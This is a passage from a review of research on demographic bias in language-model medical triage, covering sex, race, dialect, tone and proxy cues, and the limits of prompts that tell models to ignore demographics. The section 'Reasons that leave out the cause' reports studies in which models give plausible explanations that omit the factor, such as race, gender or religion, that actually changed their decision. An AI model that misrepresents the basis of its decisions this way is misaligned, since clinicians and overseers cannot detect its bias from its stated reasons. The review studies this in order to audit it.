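The example leaves out harmless causes. If migraine produced the same symptoms more often in women, a woman's total risk would be lower than a man's. Even then, a different action would be justified only if her risk were below a threshold that applied to everyone. Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) make this argument about heart attacks in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, saying that the decision to recommend urgent care should depend on the patient's absolute risk, not on whether the condition is more common in the other sex.

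Clinical guidance mostly supports Wong on this point. The crucial sign is papilloedema, a swelling of the optic nerve that a clinician can see at the back of the eye. Mollan and colleagues call for scans of the brain and the veins within 24 hours of finding it. NHS Scotland's *Emergency (same day) referral* requires same-day referral for a headache with papilloedema, and WA Health sends such patients to the emergency department. None of these instructions depends on the patient's sex.

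In the guideline, sex affects a different decision, which is how thoroughly to search for other causes. Mollan and colleagues define a typical IIH patient as a woman of childbearing age with a body mass index above 30, and anyone else needs a more thorough search. Wong's message doesn't give the patient's weight, so even the young woman might not be typical. Doctors can diagnose IIH only after scans have ruled out a tumour or clot and a lumbar puncture has shown raised pressure, so suspecting IIH is a poor reason to delay the scan.

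*Neuroimaging outcomes in suspected papilledema* reports that IIH was the most common cause of confirmed papilloedema among adults in an emergency department, at 64.5% of cases. But about one in five patients with suspected papilloedema had a mass, a clot in the brain's veins or a build-up of fluid. Everyone in this group was already suspected of having papilloedema, so the proportion with one of these conditions would probably be lower among people who report only a headache and blurred vision.

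The guidance does not establish that Wong's patient should go to an emergency room, because nobody has examined the back of the patient's eyes. NHS Scotland's *National headache pathway* suggests an urgent optician's assessment when a clinician isn't confident doing this examination. A same-day appointment might therefore be enough, but one in two weeks would be dangerous. Wong's "doctor appointment" category includes both, and many of the answers that recommended an appointment for women also called for urgent or prompt evaluation. The models also had to label each case as an emergency, urgent or routine, but the paper doesn't report those labels.

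Wong did not compare the models with clinicians and acknowledges that the study can't show whether the rate for men or for women is closer to correct. Every version at age 25 specified a sex, so it is unclear whether "man" raised the urgency or "woman" lowered it.

### Chest symptoms and anxiety

Diagnosis might also explain why two models in *EQUITRIAGE* favoured men most strongly for chest pain. Other studies have looked for a familiar human error, in which doctors attribute a woman's heart or lung symptoms to anxiety.

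Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, gave GPT-4 teaching cases chosen so that the list of likely diagnoses should be the same for men and women. In a case of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety as more likely for women than for men, according to a press release from Brigham and Women's, the Boston hospital where some of the team worked. Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) reports that the researchers found this troubling, even if real differences in prevalence might explain some such associations. Their prompt asked for the most likely diagnoses and the life-threatening ones in separate lists, which was sensible because a model can then rank panic highly without dropping the clot from the life-threatening list.

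In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) swapped the patient's sex in 50 real hospital notes about heart and blood vessel disease. They asked GPT-4o for ten likely diagnoses, 100 times for each version. The rank of the correct diagnosis differed significantly by sex in 11 notes. It was lower for women in eight and higher in three, which all involved blood clots. In four of the 11, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic higher for the woman.

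Most of these differences were small. In the note about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, anxiety ranked about 8 on average for men and 6.5 for women, but the correct diagnosis was still usually first for both. The largest difference was for an aneurysm of the abdominal aorta, which ranked 6.2 on average for men and 9.1 for women. Krieger and colleagues didn't ask how urgently the patient needed care, so it is unknown whether the changes in rank would have delayed anyone's treatment.

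A psychiatric history may make the problem worse. In *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk*, Achtari, Salihu and colleagues (2024) paired men and women with the same chest pain, making the women older so that both had nearly the same chance of coronary artery disease. GPT-4 chose the woman as being at higher risk in all five pairs. When the researchers added a psychiatric condition such as depression, it chose the man in 14 of 25 comparisons. They asked each question only once, and forcing GPT-4 to choose may exaggerate a trivial difference.

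Differences in diagnosis don't always follow human stereotypes. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* found that models diagnosed anorexia and depression less often in women than in men with the same description. The researchers suspect that allowing only one diagnosis per patient partly hid the effect of sex.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In 50 cases written so that sex shouldn't matter, four models gave men and women lists with at least one different diagnosis in 58% to 78% of comparisons. But the researchers don't describe comparing two sets of answers about the same sex, so it is unknown how often the lists would differ by chance. The lists also overlapped less when the models' temperature was higher, which suggests that chance produced some of the differences.

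The same paper argues that real base rates can't explain the models' associations between sex and disease. When the models had to guess the sex of an unspecified patient, they called every psychiatric case female, although depression and anxiety are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women. This argument is weak because a model forced to choose can give the more likely answer every time, as with predictions of survival. Asking a model directly whether sex is relevant may not help much. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) found that a model's answer could change with the gender of the clinician it was told to play.

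Khan and Paasche-Orlow entered four cases into three public symptom checkers, once as a man in his forties and once as a woman, and compared the advice as well as the diagnoses. For a possible heart attack without chest pressure, Docus AI rated the man's probability "high" and the woman's "moderate". To justify these ratings, it described such symptoms as occurring "especially in males" in his case and "especially in women" in hers. It called immediate attention crucial for him and prompt evaluation important for her. Ada Health put the chance of a heart attack at 6% for the man and 3% for the woman, but labelled it as needing emergency care in both cases.

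Several other differences favoured the woman. For example, Isabel Healthcare ranked heart attack first for her and third for the man. The researchers ran each case only once per patient and always entered the man first, so noise or the order of entry could explain any of these results.

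## Models told to ignore demographics

A hospital can try to prevent unequal triage by stating the rule in a model's prompt and listing the facts the model must ignore. The fairness prompt in *EQUITRIAGE* did this. It reduced one model's sex bias but hardly changed another's. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed instruction on ten open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

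### One extra line

The main test used records of 352 children's emergency department visits. The prompt told each model to choose an ESI level based only on the child's clinical condition and expected use of resources. It also listed invalid grounds, including race, language, insurance, neighbourhood income and housing. Each model received each case first without added context and then with one line added, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured; no coverage for medical services". There were 39 possible lines on 18 topics.

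Despite the instruction, the extra line often changed the triage level. Base Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, changed its answer in 16.02% of comparisons, and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, did so in 40.75%. A version of the Qwen model that the researchers fine-tuned on triage cases changed its answer in 5.27%. All three models gave identical answers when the researchers ran each unchanged case five times, so the added line must have caused the changes. The researchers dropped one of the ten models from the bias results because its five answers to the same case all agreed in fewer than 4% of cases.

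The exact percentages are uncertain because they don't match the paper's breakdown. Averaging the published rates for all 39 lines gives about 20% for base Qwen and 6% for the fine-tuned version. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 53% of comparisons for lines about race and language, and in 57% for lines about money and housing. The three models rank in the same order under both sets of figures.

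Every prompt included the instruction to ignore demographics, so the audit can't show whether the instruction helped. The researchers also didn't ask the models whether they agreed with the rule. To show that a model breaks a rule it endorses, an auditor would first ask the model whether a child's housing should affect triage, and then test whether housing affects its decisions.

### Shifts and group differences

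These rates compare each answer with the answer to the case without the extra line, so they include reactions to any added text. If a model chose a different level for the same 20 of every 100 children whenever the prompt mentioned any race, its shift rate would be 20% even though it treated all races identically.

Comparing groups requires comparing the effect of one line with that of another. For base Qwen and the fine-tuned version, the table shows the number of cases, out of 352, in which each line made the triage level less or more urgent. These counts follow from the published percentages.

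| Added line | Base: less urgent | Base: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 31 | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Black | 37 | 30 | 9 | 6 |
| English-speaking | 50 | 17 | 16 | 6 |
| Needs an interpreter | 31 | 60 | 13 | 6 |
| High-income area | 51 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Low-income area | 11 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Stable housing | 64 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 9 | 55 | 5 | 10 |

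Base Qwen changed its answer for 15.91% of children when the line identified them as White and 19.03% when it identified them as Black. Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a net shift towards less urgency of six cases with the White line and seven with the Black line. There is therefore almost no sign of racial bias in either direction.

Individual children might still get different levels depending on their stated race. The number affected could range from 11, if the two lines mostly changed the same cases, to 123, if they changed entirely different ones. Comparing the White and Black answers directly would give the true number.

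Language had a much clearer effect. The English line made base Qwen's answers less urgent far more often than more urgent, while the interpreter line did the opposite. McNemar's test gives about 4 for the English line and 3 for the interpreter line, so neither result is likely to be chance. The nurses in PECARN's study had the opposite bias and undertriaged children from Spanish-speaking families. A cautious nurse might defend the model's bias, because a child's history is harder to take through an interpreter, but the prompt had told the model to ignore language.

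The shift rate is most misleading for housing. It was similar for stable housing (18.75%) and unstable housing (18.18%), but the shifts were nearly always toward lower urgency for stable housing and higher urgency for unstable housing. Lines saying that the family had private insurance, a regular doctor or a clear understanding of the condition also mostly lowered the urgency. Base Qwen may treat any good news about a family as a sign that the illness is less serious.

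The paper has no such breakdown for GPT-OSS-120B. Its 40.75% could hide a large bias between groups or none at all.

Some shifts that broke the rule may have been good triage. The prompt listed concerns about a child's safety at home as an invalid ground, yet mentioning such a concern made base Qwen's level more urgent in 33% of cases. Aljohani and colleagues accept that the concern can be clinically meaningful. A nurse who heard it about an injured child would have good reason to see that child sooner.

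### Whether the fine-tuned model was just ignoring additions

As a positive control, the researchers added clinical facts that should raise the urgency. When the added line described inconsolable pain rated 10 out of 10, the fine-tuned model chose a more urgent level in 89.77% of cases, compared with 63.92% for base Qwen. When the line said the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model chose a more urgent level every time. The fine-tuned model therefore processed the added text and responded more strongly to clinical additions than the base model did.

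These are very strong signals, however, so they don't show whether the model would notice a subtle clinical change.

Fine-tuning may have worked because the training cases taught the model which facts go with which triage level. The model learned from about 117,000 cases that nurses had assigned levels to. The researchers list symptoms and vital signs among the fields in those records, but not race or insurance. The nurses' biases could still have entered through the notes or the levels.

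The fine-tuned model was also among the most stable on a second set of 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook, but its training had included 245 handbook-style cases. If these are the same cases, it was trained on the answers, and its stability on them is weak evidence that it would be stable on new patients.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Aljohani's prompt asked only for a level, but many medical models also explain their answers. Evidence suggests that doctors can't rely on these explanations to catch a biased decision. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) credits Turpin and colleagues, who raised the problem in 2023, with showing that models often choose an answer first and then write an explanation for it. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a review of 1,040 examples of reasoning distorted by cues, such as an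 answer suggested in the prompt, in which almost none of the explanations mentioned the cue.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for influences of this kind. They call a factor an "unverbalized bias" if adding or removing it flips significantly more decisions one way than the other and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

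In the search, a language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests factors that might matter. It then writes two versions of each case, one with the factor and one without, and a second check discards pairs that differ in some other way. The researchers ran the search on seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They found effects of gender, race, religion and writing style that the models did not mention, and these changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured minorities.

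Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one, saying that good credit outweighed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and rejected the other, saying that the same ratio was too serious to overcome. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

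A triage model could do the same with a fast heartbeat, calling it a warning sign in one patient and a result of anxiety in another. A doctor who saw only one of these explanations would find it reasonable. The explanation could also be true. In a borderline case, the clinical facts may really be the main reasons for the decision, and the patient's group may have only a small influence that is enough to change it.

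The individual effects are less certain than the general finding. A third of the detected biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd for results that passed a strict significance test. The intervals might be too wide because they ignore the pairing of the cases. The search also didn't cover medicine.

A mention of race doesn't prove that race influenced the answer. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts far more often than the other models, and in loan decisions it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so their search would leave out a model that rejects a factor in its reasoning and then acts on it anyway, even though this is the clearest case of a model breaking a rule it endorses.

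In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet résumés that differed only in details that signal race or gender. For 63 of them, the hiring decision changed with the candidate's group. The model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

Stated reasons may still carry some information. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was usually below 0.6. Even a correlation close to 0.6, which is fairly strong, would leave many biased answers with reasoning that looks unbiased. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which adds race and sex to medical cases, accordingly scores changed answers and stereotyped explanations as separate problems.

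### Race and sex inside the model

If a model's explanation doesn't reveal whether it used a patient's race, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers it computes in its layers as it processes text. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, examined the activations of OLMo-7B, a small open model. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States.

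The researchers then gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied the activations for the word "Male" from a middle layer. They pasted these over the activations for the name of the disease in the original request. When they doubled the strength of the copied activations, every patient the model invented was a man, while the rest of the description stayed much the same. Activations copied from the word "prostate" worked as well. Race was harder to change, because the model represented it in several early and middle layers.

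Ahsan and colleagues also tested whether these edits affected a medical judgment. They took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed the words that indicated sex, and pasted in either "female" or "male" activations. The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for the "female" versions. In the race test, it predicted a risk about eight points more often for the "Black" versions than for the "white" ones, though this result varied widely with the wording of the question. When the text stated the group instead, the gaps were 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 for race. Depression is more common in women, so the sex gap is not necessarily an error.

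A second study, Ahsan and Wallace's *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), edited a more specific part of the model. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. In two of Google's Gemma-2 models, Ahsan and Wallace looked for the feature that best predicted a patient's race from hospital notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. This feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and prison.

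The researchers strengthened the feature while the models read 500 notes and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. When the researchers strengthened features for white patients instead, the share fell by 1 point in the smaller model and rose by 9 in the larger one. The prompt asked for the patient's race before the answer, and the edited models usually wrote that the patient was Black, but they never gave race as a factor in their reasoning.

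The size of the effect probably exaggerates the role of race. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and prison, so it may partly represent violence, and strengthening it could make a patient seem dangerous regardless of race. The edit can also push the feature well beyond its normal range. The experiment is better evidence that the models associate Black patients with violence than it is of how often this association changes an ordinary answer.

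Neither study separated severity estimates from triage thresholds, but the method could help do so. An auditor could paste in "female" or "male" activations and ask for the patient's severity in one conversation and the triage level in another. If only the triage level changed, the patient's sex would be affecting the decision through something other than the severity the model reports.

Editing activations can also reduce bias, though the results conflict. In hiring decisions, Karvonen and Marks measured the average difference between a model's activations for two groups, then moved each candidate's activations to the midpoint. This cut gaps of up to 11 points to below 2.5 and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In clinical tasks, Ahsan and Wallace removed the features related to race and found almost no effect. They suspect that realistic notes mix information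 about race with clinical information, so removing one would damage the other. They also edited only one layer, and later five, while Karvonen and Marks edited every layer.

### When instructions helped

Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested an instruction on six models using two invented epilepsy patients. The models were told to imagine that any irrelevant facts were different and to answer with those facts removed, but not which facts were irrelevant. They had to diagnose one patient and decide whether to change the other's medication. Each patient had an affluent male version, such as a banker from Texas, and a poor female version, such as an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes.

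The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the man and then the woman. Each figure comes from ten runs.

| Model | Diagnosis, no instruction | Diagnosis, instruction | Treatment, no instruction | Treatment, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70, 0 | 100, 100 | 70, 0 | 80, 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80, 50 | 100, 100 | 100, 70 | 100, 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100, 30 | 100, 0 | 100, 20 | 70, 60 |
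| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0, 0 | 20, 0 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60, 0 | 10, 20 | 10, 30 | 30, 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 40, 0 | 80, 30 | 0, 10 | 20, 0 |

Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced the average accuracy gap between the man and the woman from 45 to 27 points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment. Gemini and GPT-5.2 improved their answers for the woman, which became as accurate as those for the man or slightly more accurate. Grok's diagnosis gap shrank as much as Gemini's, but mainly because it stopped diagnosing the man correctly.

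Bhansali and colleagues suggest that the instruction works well in models that are already accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit that pattern. Without the instruction, it diagnosed the man correctly every time, but adding the instruction lowered its accuracy for the woman from 30% to zero.

With only one case for each question, the results may not apply to other patients. The versions also differed in sex, origin, job and appearance at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered. Some of these differences may be medically relevant. For example, a tapeworm infection of the brain is a common cause of seizures in parts of Latin America, though the woman's normal MRI makes this infection less likely.

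Ahsan and Wallace tested a plainer instruction, which told models not to make assumptions based on race. It significantly reduced the racial gap in four of five comparisons and overcorrected in the fifth, which concerned cocaine abuse. The comparisons included pain treatment, where the smaller Gemma model had been more likely to choose treatment for Black patients and the larger one for white patients. Both differences were small, equivalent to four or five percentage points when the model was otherwise equally likely to choose treatment or not.

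Instructions that work in a short test case may not work in real use. In Karvonen and Marks's simple hiring tests, four instructions against bias kept racial gaps close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 points appeared despite the same instructions. The affected models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, so good results for other Gemini models in *EQUITRIAGE* and the epilepsy study don't show that instructions work for Gemini in general.

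Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gap in one of these realistic settings, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The stricter standard may have brought more candidates close to the threshold. A hospital that tells a model to save its last beds for the sickest patients could cause the same effect, even if its instruction to ignore demographics had worked on an ordinary day.

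## Dialect, names, language and nationality as cues

An instruction to ignore race covers explicit labels such as "Black patient", but a first name, dialect or address can also suggest a patient's race. A model that treats patients equally when their race is stated may still react to these indirect cues, because its training to be careful about race may not cover them. It may infer the patient's group from the cue and act on that inference, or it may respond differently to unfamiliar grammar without inferring a group.

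With indirect cues, the model can also make an error before it makes an estimate, by misinterpreting what the patient means. A model that misreads a symptom will misjudge its severity, even if it would have judged the same symptom correctly in a nurse's note. Better comprehension would fix this error, but an estimate gap or a threshold gap could remain even if the model interpreted every word correctly.

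### Stereotypes prompted by dialect

The best-known evidence is *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later published. The study adapted the matched-guise method, in which researchers play recordings of speech in two languages or dialects and ask listeners what each speaker is like. Here, language models read short texts in African American English or Standard American English. Some came from 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation had "I am". In prompts that never mentioned race, the researchers asked what a person who says this tends to be, and measured the probability that the model gave to various adjectives.

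When researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". The top adjectives included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" when they gave it only text in African American English. Across the models, these covert stereotypes were more negative than any that surveys of Americans had recorded since 1933.

Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook or guard, and speakers of Standard American English with jobs such as professor or economist. In hypothetical trials, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. In prompts where the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standard American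 English speakers.

These prompts gave the models little information besides the dialect. The only evidence in each trial was one text by the defendant, and the models had no rule for weighing it. A triage model would also have the patient's complaint and vital signs, which might reduce the influence of a stereotype.

The models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4, are now outdated, but two findings are still useful. Larger models understood African American English better but showed stronger covert stereotypes, so poor comprehension is an unlikely cause. Training on human feedback made the overt stereotypes more favourable without significantly changing the covert ones, although this finding comes from comparing only two models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

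In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) suggest why such training might not help. They tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American English than on mainstream English, and often gave the dialect lower scores. "We don't have a solution yet," Sharese King, one of Hofmann's co-authors, said in *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* (UChicago News).

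### Four ways to signal the same group

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested dialect on a much newer model, GPT-5.2, and on two small open ones, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The researchers asked the models about salaries, legal rights and whether to seek medical care, such as whether someone with two days of unexplained weight loss should see a doctor, but didn't repeat the job or court experiments. They signalled that the user was Black or white through a first name, an earlier conversation, an explicit label or, for Black users only, African American English.

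The direction of the bias often depended on the cue. For race, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, so this happened in the medical advice of at least two of the three models. Overall, 32.4% of the results for single cues disagreed with the majority direction for the same model and topic. The study used seven sources of cues, including three lists of names. If seven cues each pointed in a random direction, about 34% would disagree with the majority, so the cues agreed little more than they would by chance. These figures count every reversal equally, but many of the differences were small, and a reversal between two tiny effects matters less.

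Names produced almost no average difference between Black and white users, perhaps partly because the models often didn't connect the name with a race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a label, 9% to 36% from a name, depending on the list, 9.7% from dialect, and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. These guesses may not match what the model uses when it gives advice, but they suggest that a null result could mean the model didn't infer the user's race from the cue.

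Suppose a model is biased by five percentage points when it infers a patient's race, but infers race from only one name in five. The average gap in an audit that uses names will then be one point, and detecting it will take about 25 times as many pairs as detecting a five-point gap. With a flip rate of 12%, that means 9,400 pairs instead of 370.

A model can also react to dialect without inferring race. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user who wrote in African American English was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. On medical questions, GPT-5.2's answers didn't depend on the race it inferred, but each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the text added half a percentage point to the chance of a "yes". Llama 3.1 was about five percentage points more likely to recommend care to users it took to be Black than to users it took to be white.

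The models answered only yes or no to the medical questions, so the experiment can't show whether dialect changed their reading of the symptoms, their estimate of the risk or their threshold for recommending a doctor.

### Tone and typing errors

Patients also differ in how dramatically, hesitantly or carefully they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote about 200 messages from cancer patients and users of a medical forum in nine ways. They swapped the patient's sex or removed mentions of it, made the tone "colorful" or uncertain, added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the whole message in capitals or lower case. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version, and a small Llama model labeled whether each reply recommended self-care at home, a visit to a clinician, or a test or other resource.

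The table gives results for five of the changes, averaged over the four models. The figures are percentage points above the noise floor, which is the rate at which answers changed when the researchers reran the original message.

| Change to the message | Self-care advice changed | Self-care: moved to less care | Visit advice changed | Visit: moved to less care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
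| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that such changes reduce the care patients are offered, but the evidence for this is stronger for advice about visits than for advice about self-care. If both rates count all messages, a colourful tone moved self-care advice towards less care about as often as towards more, and typing errors moved it mostly towards more. For visits, swapping the patient's sex, for example, produced 4.1 points more changes towards less care but only 1.7 points more changes overall. With a common denominator, this can happen only if changes towards more care became rarer. The researchers say their results show brittleness, and they don't claim that any particular change reliably pushes advice one way.

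The row for swapped sex doesn't show which sex lost care, because it combines men rewritten as women with women rewritten as men. In a separate comparison of the sexes, the researchers found, for instance, about 7% more errors for women than for men after adding extra spaces. But these men and women had written different messages about different complaints. The same problem affects a test in which the models predicted patients' sex from messages that no longer stated it. Patients classified as women fared worse on several measures, but the complaint may have determined how a model classified them.

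Earlier research has associated uncertain and colourful language with women writers, so a model that advises less care for hesitant messages could disadvantage women even if the messages don't mention their sex. The study uses random typing errors and extra spaces to imitate patients with limited English. This is a weak substitute, since someone writing in a second language may choose the wrong word for a symptom or leave it out.

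### A comparison with physicians

A rewritten message might give a doctor a different impression too. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,356 judgments from ten physicians on original and rewritten cases. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority opinion of three physicians on the original version.

GPT-4o answered 91.7% of the original cases correctly, compared with 90.5% for the physicians. A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by ten percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. Changing the patient's sex generally lowered accuracy less than changing the tone. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also reports that models change treatment advice more than clinicians do when a patient's gender or writing style changes.

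The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority opinion was the same for both versions. Across the sex and tone changes, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but that comparison favors the physicians because the researchers selected cases on which their majority opinion was stable. The selection is more useful as a check on the rewriting, because it makes it less likely that the models were responding to a real change in the patient's condition.

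These results differ in direction from those of the 2025 study. Most models in this study recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the message often made this worse. The two studies used different models and different standards for a correct answer, so there is no general rule that an emotional or hesitant patient gets less care. Both recorded only the recommended action, so they don't show why a model would send a dramatic writer home. It might have missed a symptom among the extra words, discounted the patient's account, or applied a stricter threshold.

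### A metaphor mistaken for a symptom

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) includes a clear case of misreading. In the experiment, a language model retold 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: one clinical, one full of money and work worries, and one that drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. The retellings didn't label the patient's race or income. Twelve open models then answered a multiple-choice question about each retelling.

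In the clinical version of a frontotemporal dementia case, the patient had no hallucinations. In the third version, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis, Pick's disease, from the clinical version, but eight chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations, when they were given the patient's own words. The models apparently treated the denial of hallucinations as a sign of them.

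Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the voice with money worries and 53.1% for the one with cultural metaphors. Misreading can't explain all of this difference, because 84 of the retellings with money worries also included the original case word for word, which gave the models every fact in plain medical language. Accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than for the clinical voice (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 10.6). The extra story seems to have distracted the models.

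The patient voices differed from the clinical one in more than style. They were more than twice as long, often added a home remedy or an exposure, and came from a model set to a higher temperature. Singh and colleagues describe the voices as templates rather than representations of real communities. The models mainly had to give diagnoses and treatments, so the test doesn't show how urgent they would have judged these cases to be.

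Switching only the alphabet is a much smaller change. Many people in India type their language in Latin letters rather than its native script. *Script Gap* (2025) tests triage in both scripts, using real messages to an Indian maternal health organization that has reached more than 41 million people. It estimates that the difference in script could cause nearly two million excess errors. Since the language stays the same, poor comprehension is the most natural explanation, though the messages might also differ in spelling and formality.

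### Thirty-two facts about a patient's life

Some indirect cues are facts about the patient's circumstances. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, added one sentence at a time to 220 emergency records from Boston and asked GPT-4o mini for an ESI level. The sentences covered 32 topics, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as a safe or a dangerous neighbourhood. The two versions led to significantly different average levels for three-quarters of the topics, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such results among 32.

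Zhang treats all 32 as facts that shouldn't affect the level, and removed wording that seemed clinically relevant. But many of the sentences that remained could reasonably change a nurse's mind:

| Topic | What one version says | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Health literacy | Patient struggles to understand instructions | Could be new confusion, a reason for level 2 |
| Employment | Night-shift worker reports frequent fatigue | Fatigue is a symptom |
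| Distance from hospital | Patient arrived within ten minutes of the first symptoms | Shows a sudden, very recent onset |
| Recent hospital stay | Patient left hospital in the past two weeks | Could be a complication |
| Insurance | Uninsured patient delayed care because of cost | The illness may be more advanced |
| Domestic safety | Patient is afraid of a partner | May be in danger or hiding an injury |

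Sentences about substance use, mental health and discharge to a nursing facility may also contain medical information. But it is hard to see why the median income or crime rate of a neighbourhood should change a triage level once the nurse knows the complaint and vital signs. The seniority of the doctor on duty gives the nurse no information about the patient. A change in triage level based on neighbourhood statistics or the doctor's seniority would therefore be stronger evidence that the model had broken the rule.

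For some topics, the favourable and unfavourable versions moved the level in the same direction. Zhang concludes that the model was reacting to words without understanding them. The model may also have been reacting to the presence of an extra sentence. A version with a neutral extra sentence would have shown whether it was.

One of Zhang's examples is arrival by ambulance. In the Boston records, white patients were more likely to come by ambulance than Black patients with the same triage level. So a model that treats an ambulance as a sign of severity would tend to rate white patients as more urgent, even if it passed every swap test for race. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ambulance. One version describes a patient who recognized the symptoms promptly and came by car, and the other describes a patient who came by ambulance after a delay in finding transport. The delay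 alone might have raised the urgency.

Arrival by ambulance can also be a valid sign of severity. The auditor would need to know whether it predicts serious illness equally well in both groups. If Black patients who are just as ill more often come by car, a model that relies on ambulance arrival will underestimate their risk, a calibration error like the one that creatinine helps cause in SOFA.

### Language, location and nationality

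A patient's language, location, nationality and migration status are separate facts, although a model may infer one from another. In Aljohani and colleagues' audit, for example, the interpreter line raised urgency, but the rest of the record was still in fluent English, so the audit tested the effect of a label rather than a message from someone with limited English.

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects triage advice. Wong gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a description of a persistent headache with blurred vision and nausea in six languages, 30 times in each. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic but never in Japanese or Hindi. Its average severity score stayed between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language.

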